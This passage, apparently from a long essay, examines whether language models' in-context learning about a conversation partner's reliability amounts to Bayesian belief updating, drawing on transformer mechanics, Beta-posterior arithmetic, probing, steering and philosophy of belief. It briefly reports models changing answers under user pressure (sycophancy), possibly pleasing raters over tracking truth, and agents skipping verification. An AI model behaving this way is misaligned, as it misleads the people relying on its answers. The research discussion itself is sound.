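# Does in-context learning in long conversations count as belief updating?

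## How a language model learns within a conversation

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and these weights do not change during ordinary use. The model's answers still change during a conversation. For example, it picks up a user's preferred format or stops using figures from a source that has been wrong before. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means a change in a model's behaviour that comes from the text in its context and not from a change in its weights. The context is all the text the model reads before its next output, including its own earlier replies.

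Suppose an assistant built on such a model works through a list of questions with a partner, either a person or another AI system. The partner has answered eight of ten questions correctly, and the assistant can accept the eleventh answer or take time to check it. If the assistant accepts it, but would have checked had the partner answered only three of ten correctly, this suggests that the assistant has learned how reliable the partner is, meaning how likely the partner's answer is to be correct. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, built a version of this case as an escape game in which checking a teammate's puzzle costs a coin and a wrong password kills the agent that submits it. Chen compared each model with a memoryless baseline, which was the same model playing without any record of earlier games. A difference between the two shows that the record affects the model's behavior,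 but doesn't show how the model uses it.

### What happens at each turn

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In every layer, fixed weights compute a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The layer compares a token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, converts the match scores into positive fractions that sum to one, and mixes the corresponding values in those proportions. This operation, called attention, lets the model use the word "wrong" when it computes the eleventh answer forty lines later. The vectors that the layers compute are the model's activations. The model uses the last of them to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then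 picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

The model retains nothing between turns. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *SwiftCache* that a conversation is a series of separate requests. Each request contains the whole exchange so far, followed by the new message. OpenAI describes the requests in its developer documentation as "independent and stateless". *PATTON* (2026), a paper on hardware for serving language models, gives the input at turn N+1 as q₁r₁q₂r₂…q_N r_N q_{N+1}, where each q is a user's message and each r is a reply. The model receives the ten earlier results with the partner as part of that string.

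To avoid recomputing the whole string at every turn, serving systems cache the keys and values of earlier tokens and compute only the new ones. On a set of real chat conversations, Hu and colleagues measured a wait of 0.11 seconds before the first token of a reply with this cache and 0.72 seconds without it. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) calls the cache the model's working memory, but no opinion of the conversation partner builds up in it separately from the transcript. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the text before it, so, as *SARP* (2026) notes, the same opening text yields the same cache whenever the model and its configuration are the same. If the cache is deleted, feeding in the transcript again returns the model to the same state.

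The activations at the tenth answer do not change when the eleventh comes in, because no token has access to what follows it. If the model has formed an estimate of the partner after ten answers, a revised estimate after eleven has to appear at a later position in the text. So when a transformer "updates" on new evidence, it does not overwrite the old estimate. Later tokens can still attend to that estimate, so it can continue to influence the output alongside the new one.

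The model's own replies also become part of its input. If the assistant wrote after the second question that the partner seemed careless, that remark stays in the input at every later turn. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models accumulate evidence, therefore presents the same observations in two ways: all together in a fresh prompt, or one by one in a conversation that includes the model's responses along the way. Products differ in whether the model's earlier private reasoning also stays in the input. According to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the company's recent models keep reasoning from previous turns by default, while many older ones drop it. An experimenter who overlooks these earlier replies and reasoning may mistake the effect of the model's own commentary for the effect of the evidence.

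### Context, weights and notes

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes two nested loops. The outer loop is training, which adjusts the model's weights over a large body of text, and the inner loop adapts to a single document on a shorter timescale. Given "hello" paired with "bonjour" and "thank you" paired with "merci", a model will follow "goodbye" with its French equivalent, without any change to its weights. Lampinen and colleagues count as in-context learning any case where earlier text lowers the error of later predictions, which includes following an instruction and working out what a pronoun refers to. A definition based on any change in behaviour would be broader still, because it would include changes for the worse, such as an assistant that stops relying on a good partner because of one rude message.

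Some systems do update their weights during use. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared learning through context with learning through weight updates on 109 tasks, using an agent that learned only from its own attempts and the feedback on them. Keeping past attempts in the context raised its mean success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. Adding weight updates by reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%, so context supplied most of the gain. But having past attempts in context also often led agents to skip inspecting and verifying the current task, which bears on the partner case.

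A model can also carry experience forward in notes stored outside it. Anthropic's memory tool lets an agent write to storage that outlasts the session. When a conversation approaches the context limit, which is a million tokens on many of the company's models, Anthropic's *Compaction* replaces older material with an automatic summary. What the model can later infer about a partner depends on what the note or summary preserved. A summary that replaces "eight of ten correct" with "generally dependable" loses the counts needed for the simplest calculation of reliability. The agents in Chen's game also carried a running summary from one game to the next, so their behaviour reflects both how the model wrote the summary and how it read it.

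*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reduces the notes further. Its agents negotiate repeatedly with the same counterparts and keep only a private trust score for each one between games. In one condition, the language model only counts each counterpart's good and bad acts, and a separate program converts the counts into a score by a Bayesian rule. Given the counts, the update is correct because the program computes it, so the result is not evidence that a model can do the same from the transcript alone.

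### Bayes' rule and the partner

Bayes' rule prescribes how probabilities should change when evidence arrives. Let θ be the partner's reliability. Nobody observes θ directly. It is a latent variable, a quantity that an observer must infer. The prior gives each possible value of θ a probability before the evidence, and the posterior gives it a probability afterwards:

P(θ | record) = P(record | θ) × P(θ) / P(record)

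The first factor on the right, the likelihood, is the probability of the record if θ had that value. The denominator only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one.

If the assistant starts with no information and treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, its prior is uniform, which statisticians write as Beta(1,1). If θ stays constant and the answers are independent, the likelihood of eight correct answers and two wrong ones is proportional to θ⁸(1−θ)². The posterior is then Beta(9,3), because each correct answer adds one to the first number and each wrong answer adds one to the second. Its mean is 9/12, or 0.75, which is a little below the observed 80% because the uniform prior has the same weight as one earlier correct answer and one earlier wrong one. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, used this arithmetic to build a rating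 scheme for online traders, and Sarker and colleagues adapted it for their agents.

To forecast the eleventh answer, the assistant should average over the possible values of θ, weighting each by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive, which equals the posterior mean for a single right-or-wrong outcome, so the forecast is a 75% chance that the answer is right. A wrong answer would change the posterior to Beta(9,4) and lower the mean to 9/13, about 0.69, while a right answer would raise the mean to 10/13, about 0.77.

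How far one failure should move the estimate depends on what came before it:

| Prior | Record | Estimate | After one more failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1), no information | 8 of 10 | 0.750 | 0.692 |
| Beta(1,1), no information | 80 of 100 | 0.794 | 0.786 |
| Beta(18,2), a recommended expert | 8 of 10 | 0.867 | 0.839 |

An assistant that barely reacts to an error may therefore be ignoring the evidence, or it may be weighing the error against a long record or a favourable prior. The order of the answers makes no difference in any of these rows, because the calculation assumes that the partner's reliability does not change. For a partner whose reliability might change, Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor that gives older results less weight. With a factor of 0.9 per answer, eight correct answers out of ten give an estimate of about 0.79 if the two errors came first and about 0.66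 if they came last. Giving recent errors more weight is therefore compatible with careful estimation, and whether it is appropriate depends on how quickly partners change.

With only two hypotheses, Bayes' rule is easier to apply using odds. Suppose the partner is either good, with a reliability of 0.9, or mediocre, with a reliability of 0.6, and both are equally likely at the start. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of "good" by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a correct answer adds 0.41 to the log odds and a wrong one subtracts 1.39. After eight correct answers and two wrong ones, the total is 0.47, slightly in favour of "good". If the eleventh answer is wrong, the total falls to −0.92, in favour of "mediocre". One failure outweighs three successes in this example, so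 a model's sharp response to an error may not be an overreaction.

### A revised estimate or a different input

The best action depends on the costs of errors and checks as well as on the estimate. Suppose a check always catches an error, and an uncaught error costs 3.5 times as much as a check. At an estimated reliability of 0.75, the expected loss from accepting is 0.25 × 3.5, or 0.88 of a check, so the assistant should accept. At 0.69 the loss is 1.08, so it should check. But if an error costs as much as ten checks, it should check in both cases, and correctly revising the estimate would not change its choice. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built a benchmark in which the best choice among relying on a partner, verifying its work and assisting it follows from stated costs. Claude Sonnet 5 switched or kept its choice as the evidence required in all 36 pairs of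 histories, but it chose the best action in both histories in only 86% of the pairs, so a model can respond correctly to evidence without choosing the best action.

Context can also change a model's behaviour without the model estimating anything. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) represents a network that takes context as part of its input as y = g([x, c]; Φ), where x is the immediate input, c is the context and Φ is the fixed weights. Changing c can change y whether or not g computes an estimate. The rule "check after a wrong answer" has this form. It would make the assistant check after a failed eleventh answer, as the Bayesian calculation does at the costs above, without representing anything about the partner's reliability.

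When the assistant's behaviour towards its partner changes, it may have revised an estimate of the partner's reliability. In a transformer, every revised estimate results from a different input, so a change in input doesn't settle whether an estimate was revised. To count as a revision, the change in behaviour should depend on a quantity in the computation that represents the partner's reliability. New evidence should move that quantity in the right direction and by roughly the right amount, and the quantity should in turn affect the assistant's choice. Philosophers disagree about what more is needed to call this a belief.

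*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes p(θ | h), a probability conditioned on the history h under a single joint distribution, as Bayes' rule requires, from p(θ; h), a distribution that depends on h in some way. Putting the history in a model's context guarantees only the second, although the way models are trained gives some reason to expect it to approximate the first. In games of Twenty Questions, Choudhury and colleagues found that models such as GPT-4o often guessed things that earlier answers had ruled out. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its error rate is a poor guide to current ones, but it is still true that a distribution can depend on the history without being conditioned on it as Bayes' rule requires.

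Researchers can observe a model's behaviour or ask it for a verbal report, which is an estimate given in words or by multiple choice. *BayesBench* reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer letters, and rotates the options through the positions because models tend to favour some positions over others. A model's report may differ from whatever drives its choices, so researchers also examine its activations.

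Researchers usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a variable from activations. To probe for a partner's reliability, they would run the model on many conversations with partners of known reliability, record the activations just before the model decides whether to check, and fit a weighted sum of those activations that predicts reliability. They would then test the same weights on conversations not used in the fitting. Success would show that the activations contain the information in an easily extracted form, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have found something simpler that correlates with reliability, such as how often the word "wrong" occurs.

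Steering can test whether the model uses its representation of a partner's reliability. The researcher adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, such as the average difference in activations between conversations with reliable and unreliable partners, and observes whether the model checks more or less. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes that steering and ordinary context shift the same belief in two ways: steering changes the prior probabilities of the model's latent concepts, and added context reweighs those concepts by their likelihoods. Both add to the log odds, so on this account strong enough steering could offset a run of evidence in the text. However, if steering makes the model check more, the vector may only have made it more cautious about everything. A researcher can test for that by adding a second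 partner with a clean record to the conversation and seeing whether the model starts checking that partner's answers too.

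## What would make a change in output a change of belief

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in a model's stated answer or choice of action after context has built up. A researcher can measure this easily by running the model with and without the context and comparing the results. But the definition would also count it as a belief shift when an assistant stops relying on a good partner after one rude message. *BeliefShift* (2026) separates revision, which outside evidence causes, from drift, which comes from a bias in the model rather than from new information. To tell them apart, a researcher has to work out what change the evidence justified, and preferably also what inside the model responded to it.

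### Three claims and the evidence for each

People who say that a model updates its beliefs during a conversation may mean any of three things. The behavioural claim is that the model's outputs change as a Bayesian reasoner's would. The representational claim is that an internal state encodes an estimate and changes with the evidence. The belief claim adds that, like a person's beliefs, this state guides the model's actions and is subject to norms of truth and coherence.

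A researcher can test the behavioural claim without access to the model's activations by varying the partner's record, computing the posterior predictive for each version, and comparing it with the model's forecasts or choices. The records have to include cases where Bayes' rule and a simpler rule disagree. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, the assistant should accept an answer whenever it puts the partner's reliability above about 0.71. One more wrong answer lowers the estimate below 0.71 for a partner with 8 of 10 correct, but not for a partner with 80 of 100. A Bayesian assistant would then check the first partner's next answer and accept the second's, while an assistant that follows the rule "check after a wrong answer" would check both.

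Whether an update was good also depends on the evidence available at the time, whatever happens later. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) applies this test to models that change their answers under pressure from users. Suppose a user says, without giving a reason, that the partner is brilliant, and the assistant stops checking the partner's work. Even if the partner then gets everything right, that wouldn't justify the change. The endorsement might be weak evidence, since people probably praise good partners more often than bad ones, but it shouldn't outweigh a long record of results.

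The representational claim needs evidence from the activations. Recovering the partner's reliability with a linear probe would be some evidence, but the probe's reading should also change after each result by about as much as the posterior does, and it should distinguish between records that have similar wording but support different estimates. For example, suppose a conversation contains ten results, two of them wrong. The word "wrong" may appear equally often whether all ten results belong to one partner or are split between two, but the correct reliability estimates differ.

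A model could pass this test and still fail the behavioural one, by forming a good estimate and then not acting on it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports a gap of this kind between estimates and actions in games. So evidence for the representational claim doesn't automatically support the behavioural one, even though it reveals more about the inside of the model.

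To show that a change in output reflects a change of belief, a researcher would have to intervene on the assistant's internal state and see several different actions change in ways that fit a changed estimate. For example, if steering lowers the assistant's estimate of a partner's reliability, the assistant should check the partner's work more often, stop recommending the partner for harder work, and give a lower number when asked how reliable the partner is. The claim also needs a philosophical argument that norms of truth and coherence apply to the state.

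### Four standards for a belief-like state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes that a representation is belief-like to the degree that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Such a representation would be a pattern in the model's activations that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that the model uses when it produces text.

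Accuracy requires the decoded values to be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer, such as whether Paris is the capital of France, because true beliefs should help to explain why the model succeeds at its tasks. But a probe can find some other property that happens to coincide with truth in the test sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, retested a probing method that had scored over 80% on common facts stated without negation. When the test included sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. A probe for a partner's reliability could fail in the same way if the reliable partners in its training conversations also happened to be the polite ones.

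Coherence requires the values to fit together. A representation that gives "Paris is in France" a high probability should give its negation a low one, and "A is to the left of B" should get the same value as "B is to the right of A". In the partner case, the probabilities that the next answer is right and that it is wrong should add up to one. Researchers can test this without knowing the correct answers, but it's a weak test by itself. A model that gave every partner a 75% chance of being right and a 25% chance of being wrong would pass without having learned anything about any of them. Levinstein and Herrmann found that a probing method based on coherence was also fragile, and they point out that other properties of a sentence, such as being believed by most Westerners, would pass too.

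Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. A probe trained to detect reliability in partners who do arithmetic should also work on a partner who translates letters. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence against a uniform representation of truth. In work by Marks and Tegmark, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between positive and negated statements. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a partly practical standard, since researchers can hardly measure a belief if they have to look for it in a new place each time. Even a probe that works across all subjects might be detecting something other than belief, such as how formal the text sounds.

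Use requires the model to rely on the representation in producing its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If a researcher pushes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model switches to the newspaper, that is evidence that the model uses the representation. But many states, such as general caution, affect behaviour without being estimates of anything. The effect of an estimate also depends on the model's goals. An assistant that wants to help its partner and one that wants to exploit the partner both benefit from knowing how reliable the partner is, but they would act on that knowledge differently.

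All four standards concern a model's state at a single time, so a model with a fixed, accurate opinion of a well-known partner could meet all of them without learning anything from the conversation. The usual Bayesian standard for change is P₁ = P₀(· | E), which means that the new probabilities equal the old ones conditioned on what the model has learned, E. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that in-context learning may produce short-term belief updates, but they leave open whether language models must meet such a standard. We need a standard of this kind to determine whether a model has revised its estimate of a partner.

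### Whether norms of coherence apply to language models

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that whether norms of rationality apply to a language model depends on how its developers trained it. These norms apply to people, so a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but they don't apply to objects such as toasters.

Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. If I'm not the head chef of a French restaurant, believing that I am is a mistake, but imagining it isn't. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are there to help with prediction, so a false representation that improved the predictions would serve that purpose. The training text also contradicts itself, so a model could capture it well by being incoherent. They conclude that such a model generally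 has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. But most models that people use have had further training, and when that training rewards truthful answers, truth can become part of what the internal states are for. Coherence then matters too, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

To extend the argument to degrees of belief, they need a way to measure how strongly a model believes a proposition p. They propose

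cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability that the model gives to ways of saying yes when asked "Is it the case that p?", and ds(p) is the total for ways of saying no. The model's credence in p is as(p) divided by the sum of the two, which leaves out evasive replies. An argument borrowed from the philosopher James Joyce gives a reason for these credences to obey the rules of probability. Suppose an assistant gives 0.7 to "the partner's next answer is right" and 0.5 to "it is wrong". The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding the squared distances of these numbers from the truth, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The assistant scores 0.34 if the answer is right and 0.74 if it is wrong. With 0.6 and 0.4 it would score 0.32 and 0.72, which is better in both cases. Joyce proved that credences that break the rules of probability can always be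 improved in this way, so anyone who aims at accuracy has a reason to follow the rules.

The step from training to truth is probably the weakest. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters reward what they believe to be true, and a model may learn to please the raters rather than to track the truth. Incoherence is also hard to interpret, because a model that contradicts itself may be failing to meet the norms of belief or faithfully reproducing contradictory training text. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train models on text whose coherence they control.

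Hofweber and colleagues stop short of applying Bayesian norms of updating to present models because they find it unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. This reason seems less convincing for an agent that can check a partner's answer, run a program or open a file. The results depend on the world, and the agent can read and respond to them. Hofweber and colleagues also accept that people get evidence from communication as well as from perception, and a conversation is a form of communication.

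### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for beliefs inside the system. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, compares beliefs with personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act, think and feel in certain ways, whatever brain mechanism produces the tendency. Since Schwitzgebel thinks conscious experience is part of ordinary belief, he introduces "belief*" for systems that may lack such experience. A language model has the belief* that P if it consistently affirms P when asked, relies on P where it is relevant, rarely denies P or professes ignorance of it, and draws the obvious conclusions. These tendencies must also stay fairly stable unless new evidence against P comes in.

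Schwitzgebel's stability requirement applies directly to long conversations. If the assistant describes its partner as reliable and accepts the partner's answers, then stops doing both without any new result, he would count this against its having had the belief* at all. If it stops after a run of the partner's errors, it is changing as we would expect a believer to. His examples of models too unstable to qualify were ChatGPT 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now well behind the best systems.

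Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this kind of view into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, including a request for a probability and 13 yes-or-no decisions, some of them framed as bets. They then tried to explain all the answers to a case with one number z between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief. For each decision j they assumed

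logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

where logit is the log odds and βⱼ is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Having inferred z from some of the answers, they predicted the others. For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. The models' verbal reports were good measurements too. In the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power, above chance, that all the other answers gave together. Weaker models did much worse on both counts.

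So it is useful to describe capable models as having something like degrees of belief, at least in these settings. The werewolf game also involves a judgement about another party. But each case used a fixed body of evidence, so the main result shows that a model's answers are consistent with each other at one time, not that z would change by the right amount after another round of the game.

Game theorists use "belief" more narrowly, for a probability distribution over the hidden variables of a game, such as an opponent's strategy or cards. Sobotka and colleagues follow this usage and define a model's internal belief as the estimate that a linear probe recovers just before the model acts. They state that this definition does not presuppose that the model uses the estimate. Their main criterion is accuracy, which they can measure because the experimenter sets the hidden variable. In the game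 theorists' sense, Beta(9,3) is a belief about the partner whether a person, a language model or a spreadsheet computed it.

*A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) recounts an exchange in which an audience member objects that language models may not have beliefs like people do. The speaker replies that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. This is a fair answer for someone who needs a probability to analyse a decision, but it only defends using "belief" in that narrow sense. A result about beliefs in the game-theoretic sense can support the representational claim without bearing on the belief claim.

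### Fixed weights and rereading the transcript

One objection to calling in-context learning belief updating is that the model's weights don't change. But a model can keep an estimate outside its weights. A program that computes Beta(9,3) from ten results and Beta(9,4) from eleven runs the same code both times, and a language model's weights can serve the same function as that code. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes models in this way, with static weights and a predictive distribution that depends on the history. The fixed weights do make the update temporary and local, so another conversation with the same model starts without it.

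A better objection is that the model works from the whole transcript each time and never revises a stored opinion. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the weights connect one step of a conversation with the next, which is too little for any lasting mind. For the purposes of inference, though, rereading everything is as good as revising. If x₁ is the earlier evidence and x₂ the new evidence, then

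P(θ | x₁, x₂) ∝ P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(θ)

The last two factors, rescaled, are the posterior after x₁. Updating step by step multiplies that posterior by the first factor, while updating on everything at once multiplies all three factors together. An assistant that stored Beta(9,3) and then saw a failure would reach Beta(9,4), and so would one that counted all eleven results from the beginning. If the second assistant learns that someone recorded the third result wrongly, it can correct its count, while the first may not know which of its two numbers to change.

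Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, add that Birch underestimates what passes between steps, because attention carries forward the results of earlier computation as well as the words. They cite a study in which Claude had to find a rhyme for a line ending in "grab it". A feature for the word "rabbit" became active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the next line, and influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. By their count, the prediction at the 101st token in Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. This mechanism could carry an opinion about a partner, but the count doesn't establish whether any of the links does.

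Rereading the transcript is equivalent to revising a stored estimate only if the model has all the evidence and treats it correctly. Suppose both of the partner's errors came in the first five answers, and the software drops those five to save space. The remaining five answers are all correct, which gives Beta(6,1) and an estimate of 0.86. An assistant that had revised a stored estimate would still be at 0.75. Switching models mid-conversation can also break the equivalence, because the new model has different weights and may reach a different estimate from the same transcript.

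A subtler problem is that a model may count its own replies as evidence. If it remarked earlier that its partner seemed careless, that remark rests on results already in the transcript, so a Bayesian would ignore it. A model that treats the remark as new evidence counts the same errors twice. Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's own text can affect its estimates. They had two models reason about the same case five times, and asked for several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates was explained by which piece of reasoning preceded them, although the evidence was identical. Reasoning can legitimately bring out what the evidence implies, but chance differences between attempts are not information about the case.

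### The character and the model

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns against using words like "believes" too freely for systems that fundamentally predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and we track the truth in many areas because that helps. A model might likewise track a conversation partner's reliability because doing so helps it predict what comes next.

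Shanahan and two co-authors later described chatbots as playing characters, which raises a different objection. Perhaps the character trusts the partner, and the model only produces text that suits such a character. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, accept this picture and treat beliefs as consistent patterns in what a character says. They also found that a character can shift with the conversation. As they added more untruthful answers to the context, GPT-4 became less truthful, while weaker models stayed about the same. They suspect that only GPT-4 was good enough at in-context learning to pick up the pattern. GPT-4 is an old model now, but the result suggests that a change in what a model says about its partner could reflect a new inference about which character to play.

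Some evidence suggests that a persona affects more than a model's wording. Beckmann and Butlin report research in which a direction in the activations that marked claims as true or false depended on the persona the model had adopted. If that holds generally, a probe detects what the current persona takes to be true, and the model has no neutral opinion that each persona merely expresses in its own style.

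I don't think this defeats the claim that an estimate exists, because the network must compute something from a partner's record for a character to respond sensibly to it. But it leaves open what the estimate belongs to. Beckmann and Butlin consider the model running in one conversation, a persona within that conversation, and a persona that recurs across conversations, but don't choose among them. A researcher could keep the partner's record fixed and ask the model to play first a trusting character and then a suspicious one. If the decoded estimate of the partner's reliability stays at 0.75 while the amount of checking changes, the characters share an estimate and differ in caution. If the estimate changes, it belongs to the character, and a probe fitted to the default assistant may be misleading when the model plays other characters.

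### Estimates that fit no joint distribution

The remaining objection is that conditioning requires a joint distribution, a single assignment of probabilities to every combination of hypothesis and evidence, and a model's answers need not come from one. Suppose a model gives equal probability to having a good partner and a mediocre one, and gives a correct answer probability 0.9 from the good partner and 0.6 from the mediocre one. These numbers fix the joint distribution. The probability of "good and correct" is 0.45 and the total probability of a correct answer is 0.75, so after one correct answer the probability of "good" has to be 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. If the model gives 0.8 instead, its estimate may depend on the evidence, but it didn't come from conditioning the old estimate on that evidence, because no joint distribution fits all its answers.

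Choudhury and colleagues point out that this is generally true of language models. Sampling a hypothesis and then an answer gives a different joint distribution from sampling them in the reverse order. This mattered in their games of Twenty Questions. Their best method had the model propose possible solutions, check each one against all the earlier answers, and discard those that didn't fit. GPT-4o identified the animal in 93% of games with this method, compared with 25% when they used its raw in-context guesses. The full method also encouraged more varied guesses, so contradictions may not account for the whole difference. Still, GPT-4o was much better at judging whether a given animal fitted the answers than at producing animals that did, so its guesses failed to reflect information it had.

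None of this rules out approximately Bayesian updating. Coherence comes in degrees, people violate it too, and researchers can measure how far a particular model departs from it. The objection is also weaker for forecasts of the text itself. A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and multiplying these probabilities always yields one joint distribution over whole texts. When the model forecasts the partner's eleventh result as the next words of the transcript, that forecast is a conditional probability under this distribution. But the distribution covers only words, and nothing in it has to correspond to the partner's reliability. The texts a model learned from determine whether it must infer something like reliability to predict the words well.

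## Why predicting text can amount to Bayesian inference

Suppose an assistant works through questions with a partner in a large collection of transcripts. Half of the transcripts contain the good partner from the earlier example (reliability 0.9) and half contain the mediocre one (reliability 0.6), but no transcript states which. A model that learns to predict these transcripts has to forecast whether "correct" or "wrong" follows the partner's eleventh answer, and the best forecast depends on what can be inferred about the partner from the first ten.

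### The forecast with the lowest loss

Developers train language models on text to minimise log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Let h be the text so far, p(x | h) the frequency with which token x follows h in the training distribution, and q(x | h) the model's forecast. The expected loss after h is

−Σₓ p(x | h) log q(x | h) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

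The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the next token is, and no forecast can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the forecast q is from the true frequencies p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the best possible predictor assigns each token a probability equal to its true frequency after h.

Now suppose that every training text comes from one of several hidden sources, and that p(θ) is the share of texts from source θ. Then

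p(x | h) = Σ_θ p(x | θ, h) × p(θ | h)

The right-hand side is the posterior predictive. The forecast with the lowest loss is the one a Bayesian would make after updating on h, if they knew the share of each source. This is true even if θ never appears in the training data.

In the transcripts above, a record of eight right answers out of ten makes the probability of a good partner 0.616. The probability that the eleventh answer is right is then 0.616 × 0.9 + 0.384 × 0.6, or about 0.785, and this is the best forecast. It is also the proportion of transcripts with that record in which the eleventh answer is right. A model could learn this proportion by memorising how often a right answer follows each record, but long texts rarely repeat, so for most of them it needs a more general way to get from the record to the forecast.

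The derivation describes the optimum, but a model can come close to it without inferring much. Suppose a model ignores the record and always forecasts 75%. After eight right answers out of ten, its log loss is only 0.003 above the unavoidable loss of 0.52. After ten out of ten, the excess is 0.067. Training therefore puts little pressure on a model to track reliability unless records are often lopsided.

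The hidden source need not be a person. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives examples that range from a writing style to the parameters of a regression problem. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that in-context learning is a predictable result of ordinary training, not an exotic ability that appears at scale. They expect it especially when the data are non-ergodic, meaning that each text stays within one component of the source, so reading more of the text narrows down which component it is.

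### Documents with a hidden concept

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) first applied this reasoning to in-context learning. In the paper's setting, each document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", that stays the same throughout. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and emits tokens. A biography might move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that has inferred the concept can continue the document better.

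A list of examples in a prompt doesn't look like such a document. After "Albert Einstein was German" comes "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and a biography rarely jumps from a nationality to a new name. A reasoner who expects ordinary documents might take these jumps as evidence for the wrong concept. To see when this happens, Xie and colleagues compare each wrong concept θ with the right one, θ*, by its average log-likelihood ratio over n examples:

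rₙ(θ) = (1/n) × log [ p(examples | θ) / p(examples | θ*) ]

The posterior weight of θ relative to θ* is proportional to exp(n × rₙ(θ)). If rₙ settles at a negative value, that weight shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, and only the right concept still affects the forecast. This happens when the evidence inside each example outweighs the misleading evidence from the jumps. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per jump.

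Under the theorem, the model's most likely answer becomes the best possible one as n goes to infinity. This requires that the model reproduce the training distribution exactly, that the right concept be among those in the training data, and that the separators between examples not favour any concept strongly. Some technical conditions also ensure that the prompt never has zero probability under the right concept. We can infer little from this limit about a record of ten answers. We can derive how far one more failure should move a forecast by assuming that the model fits its training distribution exactly, but no real model does.

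Xie and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic text with five concepts and about ten million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When they trained a transformer on text with a single concept or with random transitions, more examples didn't help. In-context learning also failed on prompts from five new concepts. These results support the claim that a mixture of sources in the training data produces in-context learning, at least in this setting.

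Two other findings fit the theory less well. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers reached the same loss on unseen text but scored 81% and 85% on the in-context task, so the loss did not determine how well a model inferred the concept. Reordering the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. Order can carry some information in a hidden Markov model, but probably not enough to explain changes that large.

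### Known sources and new ones

The failure on new concepts matters for conversations because a model will talk with people unlike any in its training data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training sources to see when a model can make predictions for new ones. Each source was a hidden vector w of eight numbers. The model saw up to 16 pairs (x, y), where y = w·x plus noise, and had to predict y for a new x.

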